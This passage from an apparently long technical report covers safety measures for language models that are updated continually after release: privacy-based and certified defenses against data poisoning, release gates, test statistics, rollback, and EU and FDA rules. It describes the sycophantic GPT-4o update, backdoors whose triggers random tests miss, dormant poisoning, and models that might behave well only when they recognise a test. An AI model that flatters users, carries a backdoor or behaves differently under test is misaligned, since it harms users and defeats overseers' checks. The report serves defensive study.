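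The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of coordinated examples grows. Five such examples at level 1 give a multiplier of *e*⁵, or about 148, and δ grows too. The upper limit on an outcome that had a 1% chance is then above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The guarantee is meaningless against 250 poisoned documents.

If one person can contribute many examples, the operator should protect all of that person's examples as a unit. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) notes that user-level protection lets the same user's data enter training many times. Source caps help by keeping each user's contribution small.

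Privacy levels add up when training reuses the same data. If replay includes an example in ten updates, each at level 1, simple addition gives a total of 10, although more careful accounting can give a lower figure. If the example enters only one update, its level stays at 1 regardless of how many updates follow, as long as it affects them only through the released model. The guarantee then also covers feedback effects, such as changes in what users say to the new model. Using Adam doesn't weaken the guarantee, because Adam only processes gradients that already contain the noise.

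In practice, differential privacy can protect far more than its formula guarantees. At level 5, Noor and colleagues could not extract a single address or number from any of the four models, even with 50 copies in the data. The formal multiplier for that many copies would be *e*²⁵⁰. But the formula covers the worst possible case, and the experiment tested only a few ways of getting the models to reveal the items. The experiment therefore doesn't show that level 5 would stop a backdoor.

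### What differential privacy costs

Sha and colleagues tested private fine-tuning on four text-classification tasks with 1,024 training examples each. With the best method at each level, moving from level 10 to level 1 lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 74.5% for RoBERTa-Large and from 69.2% to 60.3% for OPT-350M. Both models are small and old, and the drops exclude any accuracy already lost at level 10. Earlier work that Sha and colleagues cite found private LoRA fine-tuning several points less accurate on similar tests.

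Learning new facts suffers more. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some about AI products that didn't exist when the model was pretrained. They then had the model write articles on those subjects and checked the individual claims.

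| Training | Correct claims about AI subjects |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Privacy level 16 | 33.8% |
| Privacy level 8 | 31.6% |

Training at privacy level 8 wiped out the gain from fine-tuning, even though that level gives very weak formal protection. The privately trained models often wrote something false when they had failed to learn something, rather than just leaving it out.

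Ramesh and colleagues also taught invented facts to GPT-2 over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At level 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At level 13 and below, it learned none, even after 900 exposures. An operator therefore can't expect a model to learn a fact from a single user's correction while differential privacy hides that correction. The method is better suited to habits that many users' examples share.

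### Certified defenses against poisoning

A certified defense comes with a proven limit on the damage a poisoning attack can do. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) proved limits on the long-run average damage from an attacker who watches the model after every update and chooses the next poisoned example accordingly. Their proofs assume that each incoming example has a fixed chance of being poisoned and that poisoned examples stay within a known range.

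The simplest case is a model that estimates an average from a stream of numbers:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × new number

If 2% of the numbers are poisoned and none is more than 10 away from the true average, the estimate will be off by at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 on average. It can be further off at any one moment, so the operator could still release a bad version. Bose and colleagues bound the average squared error, which includes these fluctuations, and use the bound to choose how much noise to add as a defense.

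They also certified linear classifiers, which make decisions from a weighted sum of the input's features. One of these judged the helpfulness of chatbot answers using features from BERT, an older language model. BERT's standard versions represent a text with 768 or 1,024 numbers, so the certified part has about that many weights. A 7-billion-weight language model has millions of times as many, and its outputs don't depend on them linearly. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

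Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certified language models against poisoning with a different method. They split the training data into separate parts, fine-tune one model on each, and have the models vote on each token. An example can corrupt only the model trained on it, so changing one example can at worst move one vote from the leading token to another. If 15 models vote for one token and 4 for the runner-up, changing five examples can at most narrow the vote to 10 against 9, and the leading token still wins.

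One test used 500 copies of a model with 1 billion weights, each fine-tuned on a separate share of 50,000 examples of tool use. For the typical test request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. But running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, versus 0.3 seconds for a single model.

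The guarantee was much weaker for ordinary conversation. With 20 models of 1 to 4 billion weights and the best voting rule, it protected roughly the first eight tokens of an answer against one changed example, but only about one token against nine. Real attacks did less damage than the proof allows. When the researchers poisoned a tenth of the data, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model and at most 5.7% on the group.

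Ghitu and Wicker leave triggered backdoors as an open problem. Continual fine-tuning adds another, because the proof requires each example to affect only one of the models. Users would react to the group's joint answers, so a poisoned example that changed one answer could influence the data that all the models train on next.

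## What should be checked before each updated model is released?

Filters and training limits won't stop every bad example, and ordinary-looking data can also cause problems. So an operator needs a release gate, a set of tests that an updated model must pass before users receive it. A model that passes can still have problems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update whose test results looked good, then had to withdraw it within days.

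### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), gave more detail. The update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early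 assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the cause.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the favorable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

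The A/B test treated users' approval as evidence for release, but approval had also been one of the rewards in training. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well on such a test. Other operators could easily repeat this weakness in their own tests.

The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

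### What the gate should test

Before testing, the operator should freeze the candidate checkpoint and write down what the update was meant to change. The tests should compare the candidate with the version now in use and with a reference model, a fixed checkpoint that has already passed full testing.

Tests of the intended change should use wordings that were not in the training data. For example, if the update teaches the model that a company has a new chief executive, a test could ask who would sign the company's next annual letter. If the model can only repeat the training sentence, the update has achieved little and still carries the risks of changing the weights.

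The updated model should still give its old answers to nearby questions, such as who ran the company before and who runs its main competitor. The operator should also check whether surprising words from the new data turn up in unrelated contexts, as "vermilion" did. If the examples share a format or a user's name, the tests should include prompts with and without that feature, because Clarke and colleagues' archaic persona appeared mainly when the user was called Michael.

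Tests of old abilities need to cover far more than the subject of the update, since Jin and Ren found that text similarity barely predicts what a model will forget. Counting the changed answers as well as checking the total score helps, because the score would stay the same if 3% of answers went from right to wrong and another 3% went from wrong to right.

Safety tests should include both dangerous requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch extra refusals like those DER caused. They should also cover honesty, flattery and willingness to accept correction.

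Unexpected changes are the hardest to test for. Hahm and colleagues trained a model on a harmless style of explanation, and the resulting model recommended whisky. No list of tests will include every such possibility, but an operator can give the old and new models the same varied, open-ended prompts and ask reviewers to describe any differences without knowing which model wrote which answer. Reviewers can then write specific tests for the differences they suspect.

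The results for each kind of behavior should stay separate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a preliminary run in which the overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not change, although two of them clearly shifted.

### What a clean test result establishes

Suppose the candidate answers 3,000 independent test prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

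(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. A model that gives 10 million answers a day could still fail 10,000 times a day at a 0.1% failure rate.

The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has about a 0.3% chance of containing it. If the trigger is a string of characters that no tester would think to write, a clean result is not evidence that the backdoor is absent.

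Reaching 3,000 prompts by rewording the same questions also weakens the result. In Kaplan's data, correlation between different wordings of a question made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large. At three times the variance, 3,000 prompts would count as about 1,000 independent ones, and the limit would rise to roughly 0.3%.

Detecting small changes requires very large tests. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and even then the test would miss the difference one time in five. By the same calculation, detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.8% would take about 190,000 replies from each model.

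A release check with many tests will also raise false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of failing an unchanged model, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. Repeating any failed test with new prompts, and blocking the update only if it fails again, cuts the chance of wrongly blocking an unchanged model to about 5%. But it also makes a harmful update more likely to pass. A test that catches a fault 80% of the time would catch it twice in a row only 64% of the time.

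Retraining a rejected update with new random seeds until one version passes is riskier still. If a harmful update has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The operator should therefore record every attempt and take all of them into account when judging the version that passed.

Even a very good gate will probably fail eventually. If each update has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a harmful change that the gate misses, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 updates is

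1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With daily updates, that takes less than three years. At Composer's fastest pace, one update every five hours, it takes about seven months.

### Why each update needs a fixed comparison

A release check that compares each update only with the previous one can miss a steady decline. If it allows a loss of 0.2 points per update, the score can fall by 20 points over 100 updates that all pass. Comparing every candidate with the same reference model limits the total loss and makes a slow decline easier to detect. Ten losses of 0.2 points would lower a score from 95% to 93%, and about 2,200 replies from each model are enough to detect that difference.

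In *STABLE*, Hoy and Celik (2025) tested a gate that checked updates one at a time. They taught Qwen2.5-7B eight passages in sequence, training a separate LoRA adapter for each, and repeated this with 12 different sequences. Before each adapter was merged, the gate measured forgetting on the passages the model had already learned. If forgetting exceeded a preset limit, the gate searched for a scaled-down version of the adapter that met the limit, going as low as a tenth of full strength. If none did, it rejected the update.

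They tried three measures of forgetting. One counted lost correct answers, and another measured the loss of confidence in the model's own answers. The third measured drift in the probabilities of tokens:

drift = average of log₂(probability in updated model ÷ probability in earlier model)

Drift is averaged over tokens that the updated model writes. A drift of 0.7 bits per token means these tokens have become about 1.6 times as likely on average. The table shows the results, with the accuracy change averaged over the eight passages.

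| Limit for each update | Accuracy change | Updates shrunk, of 84 | Updates rejected | Total drift, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points of lost answers | +5.0 points | 41 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 10 points of lost answers | +4.1 points | 33 | 0 | 1.46 |
| 0.08 bits of lost confidence | +2.7 points | 50 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 0.06 bits of lost confidence | +1.8 points | 59 | 2 | 1.84 |
| 0.7 bits of drift | +1.9 points | 15 | 9 | 1.56 |
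| 0.5 bits of drift | −2.5 points | 25 | 17 | 1.46 |

With a limit of 0.7 bits per update, the final model had drifted 1.56 bits from the original, more than twice the limit. With a limit of 0.5 bits, it had drifted nearly three times the limit. The first update in each sequence had no gate, which may account for some of the excess, but comparing each model with a fixed reference would reveal this kind of gradual drift.

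The gate that counted lost answers did best, and the stricter limit on drift left the model less accurate than it was before any updates. This is a reason to measure the answers themselves where possible, but the ranking is uncertain because the standard errors for individual passages were mostly between 5 and 10 points. The published results show that a gate can run automatically, but not how much forgetting it prevented, because they include no sequence of updates without a gate.

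An operator will sometimes need a new reference model, if only because some answers that used to be correct no longer are. The new reference should first pass full testing against the previous one. Otherwise, the decline can continue from one reference to the next.

### How reliable are the safety tests?

Safety scores can vary even when the model stays the same. Fraser and colleagues ran the same tests on the same fine-tuned model five times and got different scores. One of their models refused a request for racist text on one occasion and complied on another. The Llama models also gave unsafe answers more often, on average, at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests and covering every setting that users can change.

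The judge can also be wrong. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on several kinds of tasks. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered safety questions with a single letter. An automated judge labeled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. The safety score therefore counted the models' lost ability to answer properly as harmful behavior.

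The choice of test questions could also reverse the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model seemed safer on one set of dangerous requests and less safe on another. The pre-release check should therefore use more than one set of questions and more than one judge, and someone should read a sample of the answers.

Measuring ability alongside safety also helps the operator choose between versions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts an update to preserve the weight directions associated with safety training. Among the Llama versions tested on the mathematics task, the safest gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time and had an accuracy of 49.7%. Another gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time and had an accuracy of 67.8%. An operator who looked only at safety would have chosen the first version, giving up 18 percentage points of accuracy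 to reduce harmful answers by 0.7 points.

Kaplan holds that a safety test should give the same result when repeated on an unchanged model. The main test measured whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. It had 30 questions, each worded six ways, and every model answered the full set twice. The two sets of answers showed a statistically significant difference for only two of 40 model versions, about as many as expected by chance.

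This test could detect changes as small as about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and about 6.5 to 11 points in more variable models. A separate test with 35 harmful requests could detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the model, so a release check that relied on it could easily miss a 10-point fall in refusals. Most of the noise came from the models and very little from the AI judge, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

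Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The model can reason step by step before it answers, but operators can switch this off to save time and money. The table shows the change in how often the model turned down unneeded resources or influence, compared with a version trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
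|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

At 75%, a release check run only with reasoning on would have found no change, while users who turned reasoning off would have used a very different model. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the change. The check therefore needs to cover the model with reasoning on, off and shortened, if customers can use it in those ways.

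Comparing the updated model with one trained on correct advice separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general, but users experience both effects. With reasoning off, training on correct advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 points from the original model's. Comparing only the two fine-tuned versions would have missed this drop, so operators should also compare the updated model with the model in use and the reference model before release.

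Kaplan's experiments used two small models and thousands of training examples. A single exposure would probably have had an effect far too small for these tests to detect. The questions also looked like tests. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but couldn't rule it out. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass any release check that uses such questions.

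### Releasing to a few users first

After the tests, the operator can release the update to a small, randomly chosen share of users while everyone else keeps the old version. This exposes the model to requests that testers didn't think of. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance that it occurs at least once, and someone still has to notice it.

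The GPT-4o case suggests that the comparison should include measures that training did not reward. For example, reviewers could read random conversations with users' permission and check whether the model corrected obvious mistakes or just agreed with them. It would also be sensible to keep the trial group's feedback out of training until the update has passed. Otherwise the next version could learn from answers that the operator later decides were faulty.

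Frequent updates leave little time for faults to appear. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to recognize the problem. An operator who released a new version every five hours would have started nine or ten more updates by then, each building on the faulty model. Slowing down updates that change rewards or data sources gives operators more time to detect faults through monitoring.

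After full release, the operator should keep running the fixed tests on the live product. A new system prompt, memory feature or server setting can change the answers users get even when the weights are the same.

### Rolling back

The fastest response to a faulty update is to send users back to the last good version, provided that version is still ready to run. Changing the system prompt can reduce the harm in the meantime, as it did at OpenAI, but it leaves the altered weights in place.

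Rollback protects users but doesn't repair the training process. The operator still has to go back to the last clean checkpoint, rerun every later update without the suspect data, and put the result through the release checks as a new model. The operator also needs to review any later data that came from users' reactions to the faulty versions or from the models' own answers.

To find when a visible fault began, the operator can test saved checkpoints, halving the range each time. With 100 checkpoints, this takes about seven tests if the fault persists once it appears. But the fault may appear long after the model was trained on the data that caused it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, clean training made a dormant backdoor usable, so the last checkpoint without symptoms could already be poisoned. If paired update runs identify a suspect example, the source records described earlier will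 show which updates used it or anything else from the same source.

The training settings and test results belong in those records too. Saved checkpoints take up a lot of space. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes, so a year of daily checkpoints would fill about 51 terabytes. An operator could save space by keeping every recent checkpoint and only some of the older ones, but would then have to rerun more updates if a problem were discovered late.

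Another option is to try to fix the fault with more training. In one set of experiments, training on a single refusal repaired much of the safety damage. But this kind of patch may leave the bad data's other effects in place, and the patched model also has to go through the release checks.

### Who may approve an update?

Someone outside the training team should have the authority to stop a release, because the people who built an update have an interest in releasing it. Nobody can study a full set of results every five hours, so for frequent updates a named person could approve a class of changes in advance, setting the permitted data sources, the learning rate, the amount of training and the pass marks. Software could then release updates that meet those conditions and send the rest to a person.

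Rolling back a model should require less permission than releasing one. Returning to the version users had yesterday usually does little harm, so the engineer on duty should be able to do it immediately. Restarting the updates should require approval.

Testers' doubts are harder to handle. Very little would be released if any vague objection could block an update forever, but there would be little point in asking testers if they were always overruled when the numbers were favorable. A reasonable compromise is to delay the update while someone turns the objection into a test. In the GPT-4o case, it might have been enough to give both versions a few dozen prompts inviting flattery.

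### Which checks have evidence behind them?

There is good evidence that particular tests can mislead, but none of these sources tests a complete release gate on a product that keeps changing. Operators still have to rely on judgment for most of the numbers they choose.

| Check | Support | What the operator must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Use new wordings and nearby questions | Experiments on learning and priming | Which questions count as nearby |
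| Test with reasoning on and off | Kaplan's experiment on one reasoning model | How to test intermediate settings |
| Repeat tests and use several judges | Fraser and colleagues; Vishnubhotla and colleagues | How much variation to accept |
| Compare with a fixed reference | Arithmetic; drift in Hoy and Celik's updates | How much total change to allow |
| Release to a few users first | Engineering judgment; it failed to stop the GPT-4o update | How many users, and for how long |
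| Let testers delay a release | One incident, GPT-4o | How specific an objection must be |
| Save checkpoints and data records | Necessary for an exact rerun | How long to keep them |
| Separate training from approval | Engineering judgment | Who has the final decision |

### Legal rules for systems that change after release

European and US regulators have rules for AI that changes after sale, but these rules cover high-risk systems and medical devices, not chat assistants in general. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems include some systems used in biometrics and the administration of justice, and AI in certain regulated products.

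According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate and lists backup plans as one way to make a system robust.

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore document the kinds of updates it expects and the resulting changes in performance. It would be hard to apply that exception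 to an unplanned side effect like GPT-4o's sycophancy.

These requirements are not yet in force. According to the Future of Life Institute's page *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by Annex I. Article 15 is postponed. Article 43 is not, but there is little to assess under it until the requirements apply. The amendment does not change Article 43's rule on systems that keep learning.

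A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date doesn't have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. The amending law's explanation of this rule doesn't address whether a series of small weight updates could add up to a significant change.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that the maker can then make the approved changes without seeking separate authorization for each significant one. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, their possible effects, and how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them.

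The FDA first issued this guidance in final form in December 2024 and published the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Under such a plan, the maker of software that reads medical scans might retrain it every month on new images and check it using tests and pass marks that the FDA had already reviewed. The maker would normally need a new authorization to have the software detect a different disease, unless the plan included that change.
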